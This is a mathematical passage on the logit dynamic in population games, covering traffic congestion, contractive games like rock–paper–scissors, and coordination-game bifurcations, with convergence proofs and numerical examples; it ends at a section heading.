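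When payoffs are smooth, a potential exists if ∂F_i/∂x_j = ∂F_j/∂x_i for all i and j, which means that an extra user of strategy j affects users of i exactly as much as an extra user of i affects users of j. Games in which matched players always receive the same payoff meet this condition. So does a market in which many firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. Its potential is the total surplus of firms and consumers. A game with one population and two strategies always has a potential, found by integrating F_1 − F_2 over the share using strategy 1.

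Traffic belongs to a class called congestion games. Each strategy uses a set of facilities, such as the links on a route, and each facility e has a cost c_e(u_e) that depends only on the number of players u_e using it. A strategy's payoff is minus the sum of the costs of its facilities. Two routes affect each other only through the links they share, and an extra driver on either route adds the same delay to those links. The derivatives are therefore symmetric, and the potential is

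f(x) = −Σ_e ∫_0^{u_e} c_e(s) ds.

Adding a driver to route i raises u_e on each of its links, so the slope of f with respect to x_i is minus the delay on the route. This holds for any network and any number of towns. Martin Beckmann, Bart McGuire and Christopher Winsten used this function in 1956 to find traffic equilibria by solving an optimisation problem.

For the two roads, f = −x²/2 − (1 − x), which is highest at the Nash equilibrium x = 1. Total travel time is x² + (1 − x), so the potential includes only half of the time spent on the narrow road. The integral adds up the delays drivers would meet if they entered an empty road one after another, but leaves out the delay each driver causes for those already there. If every link's delay were proportional to its traffic, the potential would be minus half the total travel time. The Nash equilibrium would then minimise total travel time,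 and noise could only increase it.

Sandholm shows that a toll can also make the potential equal to minus the total travel time, if each driver pays for the extra delay they impose on others. On the narrow road this toll is x, in units of time, so using the road costs 2x in total. The toll moves the Nash equilibrium to the efficient even split. The logit equilibrium is also at the even split for every η, because both roads cost the same at that split.

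Without tolls, noise can make traffic worse. One of Sandholm's networks connects Home and Work by two routes, each with an expressway and a short bridge that congests easily. Half of the drivers take each route, and every trip takes 23.5. A planner adds a link that creates a third route over both bridges. At the new Nash equilibrium, 7.7 percent of drivers use this route and all trips take about 23.93, an example of Braess's paradox, in which an additional road slows everyone down. At η = 1, the share on the third route rises to 10.7 percent and the average travel time to 24.28. Few drivers use the third route at the Nash equilibrium, so noise adds drivers to it, and each one slows traffic on both bridges.

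### The perturbed potential

Even in a potential game, the potential itself can fall along a path of the logit dynamic. On the two roads with η = 0.1, a population that starts with everyone on the narrow road moves from f = −0.5 to f = −0.513. Adding η times the entropy of the state gives a function that always rises, the perturbed potential:

G(x) = f(x) − η Σ x_i log x_i.

Along the same path, G increases from −0.5 to −0.469.

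The slope of G with respect to x_i is F_i − η log x_i − η, which is the virtual payoff of strategy i minus the constant η. The constant drops out because the velocities V_i sum to zero, so the chain rule gives

dG/dt = Σ V_i (F_i − η log x_i).

The sum is positive except at a rest point, by virtual positive correlation (the strategies that gain users have higher virtual payoffs on balance), so G is a Lyapunov function. Its infinite slopes at the edge of the simplex do not affect the argument, because paths leave the edge immediately. The same argument applies to several populations of sizes m_p, with the entropy term −η Σ_p Σ_i x_i^p log(x_i^p/m_p), where x_i^p is the mass of population p using strategy i.

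No path can cycle, because G would have to return to an earlier value while always rising. The rest points are exactly the critical points of G, the states where it is flat in every direction that keeps the size of each population fixed. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that every path converges to a connected set of these points. If the logit equilibria are isolated, each path converges to a single one. In potential games with several equilibria, different starting points often lead to different equilibria.

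If the potential is concave, the logit dynamic has a single equilibrium, which is globally asymptotically stable at every η > 0. Entropy is strictly concave, so G is too, and G therefore has one maximum and no other critical points. Congestion games have a concave potential whenever costs do not fall as traffic increases. Each link's term has slope −c_e(u_e), which does not rise with u_e, so the term is concave in u_e. It is also concave in the route shares, because u_e is a sum of them. The logit dynamic therefore converges to a single state in every ordinary traffic network whose drivers all experience the same delays.

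A concave potential may have many maxima, all of them Nash equilibria. Even if every link's delay strictly increases with traffic, these equilibria can differ in how many drivers take each route, though they all have the same traffic on each link. As the noise vanishes, the entropy term makes the logit equilibrium x(η) converge to the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy. This is because x(η) has at least as high a value of G as any Nash equilibrium x*, while x* has at least as high a value of f, so the entropy of x(η) must be at least as high as that of x*.

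### Drivers who weigh time and money differently

Now suppose that roads have tolls and that drivers belong to populations that value time differently. A driver in population p has payoff −(w_p · time + toll), where w_p is the value of a unit of time. An extra driver adds the same delay to a shared road whether from population p or population q. But each unit of delay lowers the payoff by w_p for drivers in p and by w_q for drivers in q, so the payoffs no longer have symmetric derivatives and so have no potential.

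If the tolls are fixed, however, the previous argument needs only a small change. Dividing the payoffs of population p by w_p gives −(time + toll/w_p). Extra drivers now have symmetric effects, and a concave potential exists. Dividing the noise by w_p as well leaves the logit response unchanged, so the perturbed potential needs a separate noise level η/w_p for each population. This perturbed potential again rises along every path, and the dynamic converges to a single state on any network.

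This method fails if tolls on some roads vary with traffic. In an example from Cianfanelli and Como, two populations, each of mass 1, choose among three parallel roads. One population can represent drivers who care only about time, and the other drivers who care only about money. Here z_1 and z_2 are the total masses of drivers on roads 1 and 2.

| Road | Travel time (the only cost to population 1) | Toll (the only cost to population 2) |
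|---|---|---|
| 1 | z_1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | z_2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

Traffic causes delay on road 1, while a toll that rises with use keeps the travel time on road 2 constant. Population 1 never uses road 3 at a Nash equilibrium because road 2 is faster, and population 2 never uses road 1 because road 3 is cheaper. In the unique Nash equilibrium, all of population 1 uses road 1 and all of population 2 uses road 2. This equilibrium is not strict, because roads 1 and 2 then take equally long and roads 2 and 3 have the same toll.

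On road 1, an extra driver from population 2 delays population 1, but an extra driver from population 1 does not delay population 2. Rescaling each population's payoffs cannot make these effects equal, because one of them is zero.

The game is not contractive either. In a contractive game, players who switch gain less on the strategies they join than on those they leave. Formally, Σ (y_i − x_i)(F_i(y) − F_i(x)) is at most zero for any two states x and y, where the sum runs over the strategies of all populations. A game is weighted-contractive if this becomes true once each population's part of the sum has a suitable positive weight α_p. Cianfanelli and Como compare two states:

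- At x, all of population 1 is on road 1, while one third of population 2 is on road 2 and two thirds on road 3.
- At y, one third of population 1 is on road 1 and two thirds on road 2, while all of population 2 is on road 1.

Between x and y, two thirds of population 1 leaves road 1. Travel time on road 1 still rises from 1 to 4/3, because drivers from population 2 move onto it. The time on road 2 remains 1, so the drivers who switched do better there than they would on road 1. Population 1 contributes (−2/3)(−1/3) = 2/9 to the sum. In population 2, one third leaves road 2 while its toll rises from 1/3 to 2/3, which contributes 1/9. The weighted sum is (2α_1 + α_2)/9, which is positive for any positive weights.

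### Monotone separable games

When a game has no potential and is not contractive, proving convergence requires another method. Cianfanelli and Como (2019), in *On stability of users equilibria in heterogeneous routing games*, found one for drivers on parallel roads and later extended it to a class they call monotone separable games. In these games, a strategy consists of one choice at each of several stages, such as a bridge and then a tunnel. Its payoff is a sum of terms, one for each stage, and each term depends only on how many players make the same choice at that stage. A term never rises as more players make that choice, but its form may differ between populations. Populations may also contribute differently to congestion. For example, a truck may take up as much room as three cars, as long as it does so on every road.

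Their main theorem states that every monotone separable game has a globally asymptotically stable logit equilibrium for every η > 0. As η falls to zero, this equilibrium moves along a smooth curve toward a single Nash equilibrium.

The proof tracks the total traffic on each road instead of the choices of each population. With a single stage and equal contributions to congestion, let z_a be the total mass of drivers on road a, and let L_a^p(z) be the probability that a reviser from population p chooses it. Adding the logit dynamics of all populations gives

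dz_a/dt = Σ_p m_p L_a^p(z) − z_a.

Payoffs depend only on total traffic, so these equations determine how z changes without any further information about who is on which road.

Suppose two paths, A and B, start from different states. Let D be the sum over all roads of the absolute difference in traffic between A and B, and call a road *busier* if it carries more traffic on A than on B. Both paths have the same total mass of drivers, so the excess traffic on the busier roads equals the shortfall on the others, and D is twice the excess.

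Drivers leave each road at a rate equal to its traffic, so departures alone would shrink the excess at a rate equal to its size. Arrivals cannot offset this. On path A, the busier roads have payoffs no higher than on path B, and all other roads have payoffs no lower. A reviser from any population is therefore no more likely to choose one of the busier roads on A than on B. It follows that dD/dt ≤ −D, and therefore

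D(t) ≤ exp(−t) · D(0).

Cianfanelli and Como derive this inequality from the derivatives of the velocities. An extra driver on one road never reduces the rate at which traffic grows on another, and the driver's effects on all the rates sum to −1. Together, these properties imply that the sum of absolute differences shrinks.

After three units of time, less than 5 percent of the initial difference remains, whatever the noise level. The difference often shrinks faster than this. For example, if one population starts entirely on the narrow road and another entirely on the wide road, with η = 0.1, the narrow road's share initially falls at a rate of 0.5 in the first population and rises at a rate of almost 1 in the second. The gap of 1 between them therefore begins to close at a rate of almost 1.5, while the theorem guarantees only a rate of 1.

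The inequality also rules out a second equilibrium level of traffic, since the difference between two rest points would have to shrink while neither moved. Total traffic therefore converges to the same values from every starting point. The choice probabilities of each population depend only on total traffic, so they converge too, and each population's state follows them to a limit. (The distance between the full states, which record who is on which road, need not shrink at every moment.)

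If a trip has several stages, the proof can treat each stage separately under the logit formula. A route's payoff is the sum of its stage payoffs, so the exponential of the payoff is a product with one factor for each stage. When we add the probabilities of all routes that use a given bridge, the tunnel factors cancel. A driver's choice of bridge therefore follows a logit rule that depends only on bridge traffic, and the comparison of paths A and B works at each stage.

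This independence between stages also determines which Nash equilibrium the logit equilibria approach. In another example from Cianfanelli and Como, drivers choose between roads 1 and 2 and then between roads 3 and 4. At every Nash equilibrium, a quarter of one population uses road 1 and a quarter of the same population uses road 3, but the share using both can be anything from zero to 1/4. Because logit choices at the two stages are independent, this share approaches 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16 in the limit.

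The example with time-minded and money-minded drivers is monotone separable with one stage, so it converges at every noise level. At η = 0.1, population 2 almost never uses road 1, and population 1 almost never uses road 3. Population 1 so faces nearly the same choice as the drivers in the two-road example, and 83.7 percent of it takes road 1. Almost all of the other 16.3 percent takes road 2, which raises the toll there for population 2. Only 73.5 percent of population 2 takes road 2, and almost all the rest takes road 3.

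### Road networks with different kinds of drivers

If all drivers experience the same delays, or differ only in how they weigh time against fixed tolls, the perturbed potential guarantees convergence on every network. If drivers differ in other ways, the theorem covers trips between one origin and one destination over parallel routes, or over several sets of parallel routes joined end to end. Cianfanelli and Como assume every driver can use every route, but the comparison of paths A and B also works if some roads are closed to some populations, since it treats each population separately.

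The argument can fail if routes share a road and then separate. Extra traffic on one route then slows the other route too, so the roads that are no busier may still belong to slower routes. Cianfanelli and Como give an example with two roads, north and south, leading out of the origin. Each ends at a junction from which two more roads lead to the destination, so there are four routes. The three populations have masses 1.2, 1 and 1, and their delay functions differ. There are two strict Nash equilibria:

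| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium A: road taken | north | south | south |
| Equilibrium A: cost of the trip | 40.4 | 43 | 41 |
| Equilibrium B: road taken | south | north | north |
| Equilibrium B: cost of the trip | 40.4 | 41 | 43 |

Any driver who switched routes at either equilibrium would be at least 0.2 worse off, so both equilibria are strict. When noise is low, each strict equilibrium has a stable logit equilibrium near it, so paths cannot all converge to one state. Cianfanelli and Como simulated the dynamic in a closely related example at η = 0.05 from two starting states, and the two paths approached different strict equilibria. When noise was high enough, their simulations showed a single globally stable state.

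Igal Milchtaich determined which networks rule out such multiplicity when all drivers share an origin and destination. The total traffic on each link is the same at every Nash equilibrium, for all strictly increasing delay functions, exactly when the network consists of one or more of what he calls nearly parallel networks, connected in series. This family includes parallel networks. For the other networks in it, convergence remains an open question when drivers perceive delays differently. Unique equilibrium traffic does not guarantee convergence, since in some games with a single Nash equilibrium the population never settles down. Convergence is also an open question when such drivers travel between several pairs of towns.

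## Zero-sum rock–paper–scissors: convergence in contractive games

In rock–paper–scissors, Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If members of one large population meet at random, the payoffs are

F_R = x_S − x_P, F_P = x_R − x_S, F_S = x_P − x_R.

In this zero-sum game, one player's win is the other's loss, so the average payoff in the population is zero at every state. The only Nash equilibrium is x* = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where all three strategies have a payoff of zero.

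This game has no potential. Its states form an equilateral triangle with x* at the centre. If the state moves from x* toward Rock, Paper's payoff rises, Scissors' payoff falls by the same amount, and Rock's payoff does not change. The payoffs therefore push the population at right angles to its displacement, in the same direction round the centre everywhere. A potential would have to rise all the way round a circle centred on x* and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Proving convergence therefore requires a different Lyapunov function.

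### Imitation circles and logit spirals inward

Whether the population converges at all depends on how players revise. Under the replicator dynamic, a standard model of growth by imitation, each strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average:

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − Σ x_j F_j).

The average payoff is zero in this game, so log x_i changes at rate F_i. The three payoffs also sum to zero, so the product x_R · x_P · x_S never changes. States with the same product form a closed loop around x*, and the population travels round its loop forever. For example, if it starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the product stays at 1/32, whereas the product at x* is 1/27.

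Only the long-run average of the state converges. The shares stay away from zero, so their logarithms stay within fixed bounds, and each strategy's average payoff over a long period approaches zero. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the average state approaches x*, the state at which all payoffs are zero. Sandholm extends this argument to all single-population matching games, as long as the path stays away from the edge of the simplex.

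Close to x*, the replicator velocity is approximately F/3, which points sideways. The logit response there is approximately x* + F/(3η), so the logit velocity is

dx/dt ≈ (x* − x) + F/(3η).

The first term points straight at the centre, because players leave every strategy at the same rate and so common strategies lose the most users. The second term is the replicator velocity divided by η, and it only rotates the state around the centre. The distance to x* therefore shrinks like exp(−t) at every noise level, and η affects only the speed of rotation. At η = 0.1, one turn takes about 1.1 units of time, during which the distance falls to about a third of its initial value. At η = 1, a turn takes 10.9 units, and the distance falls almost to zero.

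### Contractive games

This calculation is valid only near x*. A proof for all starting points can use the fact that payoffs in this game, as in all contractive games, never push the population away from equilibrium.

Let z be a list of small changes in the shares that sum to zero within each population, and let DF(x) be the matrix of payoff derivatives, so that DF(x)z lists the resulting changes in payoffs. A game with smooth payoffs is contractive if

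z · DF(x)z ≤ 0

at every state x and for every such z. Integrating this inequality along the line between two states gives the earlier definition, which compares payoffs at those states. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call the condition self-defeating externalities, since switching between two strategies never increases the advantage of the one joined.

In standard rock–paper–scissors, a change z in the population shares produces a change in payoffs at right angles to z, so z · DF(x)z is always zero. If a win gives a payoff of w and a loss gives −l, the expression equals −(w − l)/2 · Σ z_i², so the game is contractive exactly when w ≥ l. When w < l, the dynamics can cycle at low noise.

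A game with one population and two strategies is contractive if the advantage of strategy 1, F_1 − F_2, never rises as more of the population plays it. The commuters' choice between two roads meets this condition, but the choice between two technical standards does not. Hawk–Dove, a model of animals that fight over food or share it, is also contractive. Its payoffs are F_H = 2x_D − x_H and F_D = x_D, so the advantage of fighting is 1 − 2x_H, which falls as fighting spreads.

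In a potential game, z · DF(x)z is the second derivative of the potential in direction z, so the game is contractive exactly when its potential is concave. A game without a potential can also be contractive. For example, if a potential game satisfies z · DF(x)z < 0 for every nonzero tangent vector z, the inequality still holds after small payoff changes that leave the game without a potential.

The war of attrition is a contractive game in which two players wait for a prize worth v. Strategy k is to leave after the kth of several possible waiting times, at a cost c_k that does not fall with k. When the first player leaves, both pay the cost of the time waited so far and the other takes the prize. Players who leave together split it. The two payoffs always sum to v minus twice the cost of the shorter wait, and from this one can derive

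z · Az = −Σ_{k≥2} (c_k − c_{k−1}) T_k²,

where A is the payoff matrix and T_k is the change in the share of players willing to wait at least until time k. No term on the right is positive, so the game is contractive whatever the prize is worth.

### Matching between two populations

The condition is much more restrictive when each player meets only members of another population. Each population's payoffs then depend only on the other's shares, so if the two populations change their shares by z_1 and z_2, every term of z · DF(x)z contains one factor from z_1 and one from z_2. Reversing the sign of z_1 reverses the sign of the whole expression, so it can be nonpositive for all changes only if it is always zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm conclude that such a game is contractive only if it is equivalent to a zero-sum game. They also cite a result by Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins on stochastic fictitious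 play, in which players respond with noise to the average of their opponents' past play. With two player roles, this process converges to an interior equilibrium only in games that are essentially zero-sum.

Weighting the populations differently relaxes the condition slightly. In the earlier unequal version of matching pennies, suppose the share of Row players choosing Up rises by a and the share of Column players choosing Left rises by b. Row contributes 12ab to z · DF(x)z and Column contributes −4ab. The sum is positive when a and b have the same sign, so the game is not contractive. Multiplying Column's contribution by 3 makes the sum zero for all a and b. Tripling both Column's payoffs and its noise level has the same effect and leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the convergence proof below still applies.

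Congestion games can satisfy the strict inequality because drivers from the same town slow one another down. Games in which players meet members of their own population as well as outsiders can also satisfy it.

Sandholm proves that, under matching between populations, no Nash equilibrium with all strategies in use can be asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic, whatever the payoffs. After a suitable change of speed, the dynamic preserves the volume of any set of starting states, whereas convergence to an asymptotically stable point would shrink the volume of a set of nearby states towards zero. In ordinary matching pennies, the replicator dynamic circles the even split, while the logit dynamic converges to it.

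### The gain still available

For a contractive game with one population, the following function proves convergence:

Λ(x) = η log Σ exp(F_i(x)/η) + η Σ x_i log x_i − Σ x_i F_i(x).

The first term is the maximum value of the entropy problem behind logit choice. The other two terms subtract the value of the same objective at the population's current mix x. Λ is therefore how much the population could still gain in that objective if payoffs stayed as they are. It is never negative, and is zero only when x = L(x).

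Λ also measures how far the current shares are from the choice probabilities of revisers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of x from y is

D(x‖y) = Σ x_i log(x_i/y_i),

which is zero if the two lists are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so D(x‖y) and D(y‖x) generally differ. Substituting log L_i = F_i/η − log Σ exp(F_j/η) into D(x‖L(x)) and multiplying by η gives Λ(x).

For example, suppose everyone plays Rock and η = 0.1. Paper has payoff 1, Rock 0 and Scissors −1, so revisers almost always choose Paper. The population's entropy and average payoff are both 0, so Λ is very close to 1, the gain from switching to Paper.

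To show that Λ falls, write V = L(x) − x for the velocity and differentiate each term along a path:

- The first term changes at rate Σ L_i dF_i/dt, because L_i is the derivative of η log Σ exp(F_j/η) with respect to F_i.
- The second changes at rate η Σ V_i log x_i, since the velocities sum to zero.
- The third changes at rate −Σ V_i F_i − Σ x_i dF_i/dt.

Adding these rates and using dF/dt = DF(x)V gives

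dΛ/dt = V · DF(x)V − Σ V_i (F_i − η log x_i).

The first part is at most zero because the game is contractive. The second part is the negative of the inner product of velocities and virtual payoffs. This inner product is positive except at rest points, by virtual positive correlation. Λ therefore strictly decreases whenever the population is not at a rest point.

Hofbauer had used this function for random matching in one population before he and Sandholm extended it to nonlinear payoffs, several populations and other cost functions. With several populations, Λ is the sum of one such expression per population, each weighted by that population's size. Control engineers can also prove convergence using passivity, a property of systems whose stored energy, suitably defined, never rises by more than the energy supplied.

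The proof depends on the choice rule more than the corresponding proof for potential games does. A potential function captures the players' incentives, so it rises under any dynamic with positive correlation. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a dynamic that has this property but fails to converge in some contractive games. Logit choice probabilities are also the partial derivatives of a single function, η log Σ exp(F_j/η). The proof needs this to combine the terms containing dF_i/dt into V · DF(x)V.

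### How fast the gap closes

The same calculation gives a rate. The inner product of velocities and virtual payoffs equals

η Σ (L_i − x_i)(log L_i − log x_i) = η D(x‖L) + η D(L‖x).

The first term on the right is Λ itself and the second is never negative. Therefore

dΛ/dt ≤ −Λ, and so Λ(t) ≤ exp(−t) · Λ(0).

This is the same guaranteed rate as for traffic differences in monotone separable games, and it also holds at any noise level. Near a rest point, the two divergences are almost equal, so Λ shrinks at least about twice as fast as the bound requires.

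As η goes to zero, Λ becomes the difference between the best payoff and the average payoff. Sandholm proves that this difference shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t) under the best response dynamic. In standard rock–paper–scissors it shrinks at exactly this rate. For example, if everyone starts on Rock, revisers choose Paper until time log 3 ≈ 1.1, when Scissors becomes equally good. Until then the best payoff equals the share still using Rock, which is exp(−t). So no faster rate can hold for all contractive games at all noise levels.

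The bound is on payoffs, and the corresponding bound on distance depends on the noise level η. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of the absolute differences between L(x) and x is at most √(2Λ/η). When η is small, a population can therefore have little left to gain and still be some distance from rest, because strategies have nearly equal payoffs over a wide area around a mixed equilibrium.

### Only one rest point

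A contractive game has exactly one logit equilibrium at each noise level. Suppose x and y were two different ones. Virtual payoffs are equal across strategies at each of them, and the differences y_i − x_i sum to zero, so

Σ (y_i − x_i)(F_i(y) − F_i(x)) − η Σ (y_i − x_i)(log y_i − log x_i) = 0.

But the first sum is at most zero because the game is contractive, and the second is positive because the logarithm is increasing. The left side would therefore be negative, a contradiction. Since Λ is zero only at this rest point and falls everywhere else, the rest point is globally asymptotically stable.

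A contractive game may have many Nash equilibria, which form a convex set. Sandholm gives an example with four strategies and payoffs

F = (x_4 − x_2, x_1 − x_3, x_2 − x_4, x_3 − x_1).

The game's Nash equilibria form the line segment from (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The logit equilibrium is the midpoint, (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), for every η.

The midpoint has the highest entropy of all these equilibria. The earlier result about entropy in concave potential games holds for contractive games too. To prove it for one population, let x be the logit equilibrium and x* any Nash equilibrium. No mix of strategies earns more than x* at the payoffs F(x*), so Σ (x_i − x*_i) F_i(x*) ≤ 0. In a contractive game, the same inequality must then hold at the payoffs F(x). These equal η log x_i plus a constant, which gives

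Σ x_i log x_i ≤ Σ x*_i log x_i ≤ Σ x*_i log x*_i.

The last step holds because D(x*‖x) is nonnegative. The logit equilibrium therefore has at least as much entropy as every Nash equilibrium, and it approaches the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

### When one win counts double

In the standard game, the logit equilibrium coincides with the Nash equilibrium at every noise level. All strategies have the same payoff at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so revising agents choose uniformly, which leaves the population's shares unchanged.

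If Rock's win over Scissors counts double, for the loser as well as the winner, the payoff matrix has rows (0, −1, 2), (1, 0, −1) and (−2, 1, 0), with the strategies in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. The game is still zero-sum and therefore contractive, so the logit dynamic has one rest point and every path converges to it. The Nash equilibrium is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Half the population plays Paper there, so Rock's losses to Paper cancel its larger gains against Scissors.

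At the Nash equilibrium all payoffs are zero, so only a third of revisers choose Paper and its share begins to fall. The population can rest only where Paper's payoff is far enough above those of Rock and Scissors to maintain its larger share. For small η, it must exceed each of them by about η log 2. As a result, the rest point does not lie in the direction of the uniform state, which would mean less Paper and more of the other two.

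Paper earns x_R − x_S, so its payoff rises if Rock gains users at the expense of Scissors. If a share δ moves from Scissors to Rock, Paper's payoff rises by 2δ and the other two payoffs each fall by 2δ. Setting 4δ = η log 2 gives δ ≈ 0.173η, and the rest point is approximately

(1/4, 1/2, 1/4) + η · (0.173, 0, −0.173).

Reducing Paper's share would not have produced the required advantage, because it would have helped Rock and hurt Scissors.

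The exact rest point satisfies three equations, 4x_R = 1 + η log(x_P/x_S), 4x_P = 2 − η log(x_R/x_S) and 4x_S = 1 − η log(x_P/x_R). Their numerical solutions are:

| Noise level η | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.497 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.444 | 0.217 |
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.389 | 0.239 |
| infinite | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

As noise increases, the rest point takes an indirect path to the uniform state. The share of Scissors first falls, then rises, while the share of Rock rises above one third and then falls back toward it. Rock stays slightly above one third even at high noise, because it has the highest payoff when the population is nearly uniform.

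With two strategies, the logit equilibrium can only move toward or away from the even split. Here the initial shift is at right angles to the direction of the uniform state because the payoffs are zero-sum. If d is the shift per unit of noise, equal virtual payoffs require Ad to equal log x* plus a constant. In a one-population zero-sum game d · Ad is zero, so Σ d_i log x*_i is also zero, and a small amount of noise leaves the entropy unchanged to first order. If the game is strictly contractive, d · Ad is negative whenever there is a shift, so the entropy rises to first order.

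### Evolutionarily stable states

Biologists reached a related condition by asking whether a population can resist invasion. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973 for populations in which everyone uses the same, possibly mixed, strategy. Sandholm applies the same definition to population states. A state x* is evolutionarily stable if

Σ (x*_i − y_i) F_i(y) > 0

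for every other state y close to it. A small group that entered the population at y and divided itself among the strategies as in x* would earn more, on average, than the players already there. Every evolutionarily stable state is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. In standard rock–paper–scissors the sum is zero for every y, so the equilibrium narrowly fails the test.

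Suppose payoffs come from random matching in one population and x* is an evolutionarily stable state with all strategies in use. All strategies have the same payoff at x*, so Σ (x*_i − y_i) F_i(x*) is zero. Subtracting this from the condition above gives z · Az < 0 for z = y − x*. The nearby states y lie in every direction from x*, so the whole game is strictly contractive and all paths of the logit dynamic converge to one state.

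Evolutionary stability is only local when payoffs are nonlinear. Let x be the share using strategy 1, and suppose strategy 1's payoff advantage is (0.2 − x)(0.5 − x)(0.8 − x). The advantage falls through zero at x = 0.2 and again at x = 0.8, so both states are evolutionarily stable. It rises through zero at x = 0.5, so the game is not contractive and the global theorem does not apply.

Sandholm proves a local theorem for such cases. Let x* be a Nash equilibrium with all strategies in use, and suppose that z · DF(x*)z < 0 for every nonzero z. Then some fixed neighbourhood of x* contains exactly one logit equilibrium for all sufficiently small η. This logit equilibrium is asymptotically stable and converges to x* as η goes to zero. The example has one such equilibrium near 0.2 and another near 0.8.

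The proof again uses Λ, which at zero noise is the difference between the best and the average payoff and has a strict local minimum at x*. Λ varies continuously with η, so at low noise it still has a minimum close to x*. The payoff condition holds throughout a small neighbourhood, so Λ falls along all paths there except at rest points. The minimum is therefore a stable rest point, and the uniqueness argument for contractive games rules out a second rest point nearby.

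A state can be stable without meeting this condition. Sandholm discusses a game devised by Christopher Zeeman, with payoff rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). The uniform state is a Nash equilibrium but not evolutionarily stable. Its stability can still be checked with eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which small displacements from a rest point grow or shrink like exp(λt). Under the replicator dynamic they are −1/3 ± i√2/3, and the real part is negative, so nearby paths spiral in. When the uniform state is a Nash equilibrium, each replicator eigenvalue λ corresponds to a logit eigenvalue λ/η − 1 at noise level η. The uniform state in Zeeman's game is therefore stable under the logit dynamic at every noise level. At low noise it does not attract every path, because the state in which everyone uses strategy 1 is a strict Nash equilibrium and has its own stable logit equilibrium nearby.

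## Coordination games: several rest points and the noise at which they vanish

In a coordination game, a strategy becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The logit dynamic can then have several rest points, and the starting state determines which one the population reaches.

Take two equally good technical standards with payoffs F = (x_1, x_2). The Nash equilibria are the two states in which everyone uses the same standard and the even split between them. If x is the share using standard 1, its payoff advantage is 2x − 1, and the logit dynamic is

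dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/η)) − x.

The even split is a rest point at every noise level η. If a small share ε of the population moves from standard 2 to standard 1, standard 1 gains a payoff advantage of 2ε, which raises the probability of choosing it by about ε/(2η). The outflow from standard 1 rises by ε. The displacement therefore changes at a rate of 1/(2η) − 1 times its own size. It grows if η is below 1/2, making the even split unstable, and shrinks if η is above 1/2, making it stable.

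The same threshold determines whether other rest points exist. Let m = 2x − 1 be the lead of standard 1. A rest point satisfies

m = tanh(m/(2η)),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is concave for positive m. Its slope at m = 0 is 1/(2η). If this slope is at most 1, the curve stays below the diagonal for all positive m, so the even split is the only rest point. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve starts above the diagonal and crosses it once, because it never exceeds 1. By symmetry there is another crossing at a negative m. These two outer rest points are stable.

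At η = 0.25, 97.9 percent of the population uses the leading standard at a stable rest point. The share is 85.5 percent at η = 0.4 and only 62 percent at η = 0.49. Just below the threshold the lead is approximately √(3(1 − 2η)), so it collapses quickly as η approaches 1/2. Mathematicians call this change a pitchfork bifurcation, since a plot of the rest points against η has the shape of a fork. (The perturbed potential changes from two peaks to one at the same point.)

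Convergence is slow near the threshold. At η = 0.55, one standard's small lead over the other takes 7.6 units of time to halve. At exactly η = 1/2, the lead shrinks like √(3/(2t)), so it is still about 10 percentage points after 150 units of time.

### When one standard is better

In the earlier game F = (x_1, 2x_2), standard 2 is the better standard. The table gives the percentage of the population using standard 2 at each rest point.

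| Noise level η | Lower stable point | Unstable point | Upper stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 0 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 30.6 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 26.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 18.5 | 99.9 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 99.3 |
| 1 | none | none | 80.4 |

As η rises, the lower stable point and the unstable point approach each other, meet and vanish. With d for the share using standard 2, every rest point satisfies

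log(d/(1 − d)) = (3d − 1)/η.

Where two rest points meet, the curve on the left is tangent to the line on the right, so their slopes are also equal, which gives 1/(d(1 − d)) = 3/η. Solving this together with the rest-point equation gives d ≈ 0.122 and η ≈ 0.321. This is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The upper stable point is not involved and exists at every noise level.

Suppose nearly everyone uses standard 1 at η = 0.2 and the noise then slowly rises. The share using standard 2 climbs from 0.75 percent to about 12 percent. Once η passes 0.321, no rest point remains in this region, and the population moves to the other stable point, where 99.8 percent use standard 2. If η later falls back to 0.2, the population stays with standard 2. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis. In this game the change is permanent, since the upper stable point never disappears and no later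 change in noise can dislodge the population from it. (Random events in a finite population can eventually do so.)

A short period of high noise may not be enough to switch the population to standard 2. If η jumps from 0.2 to 0.4 and later returns to 0.2, the population switches only if standard 2's share has passed 26.5 percent, the unstable rest point at η = 0.2, by the time the noise falls. This takes about 4.3 units of time. The switch is much slower if the noise rises only slightly past the threshold, because inflow and outflow still nearly balance where the two rest points used to be. If everyone starts on standard 1, standard 2 reaches a majority after 5.6 units of time at η = 0.4 and after about 20 at η = 0.33.

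When the standards are equally good, a period of high noise causes no permanent change. Above η = 1/2, the more common standard's lead shrinks but never reverses, so that standard recovers when the noise falls. If the noise stays high for long enough, however, the lead becomes so small that a slight disturbance could reverse it.

Hysteresis can also occur in both directions if the value of a standard changes while the noise stays fixed. Cianfanelli and Como write the payoffs as (x_1, γx_2), where γ is the relative value of standard 2. At η = 0.25, a population on standard 1 switches only when γ rises above 4.28, and then stays with standard 2 until γ falls below 0.68.

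### The number of rest points with two strategies

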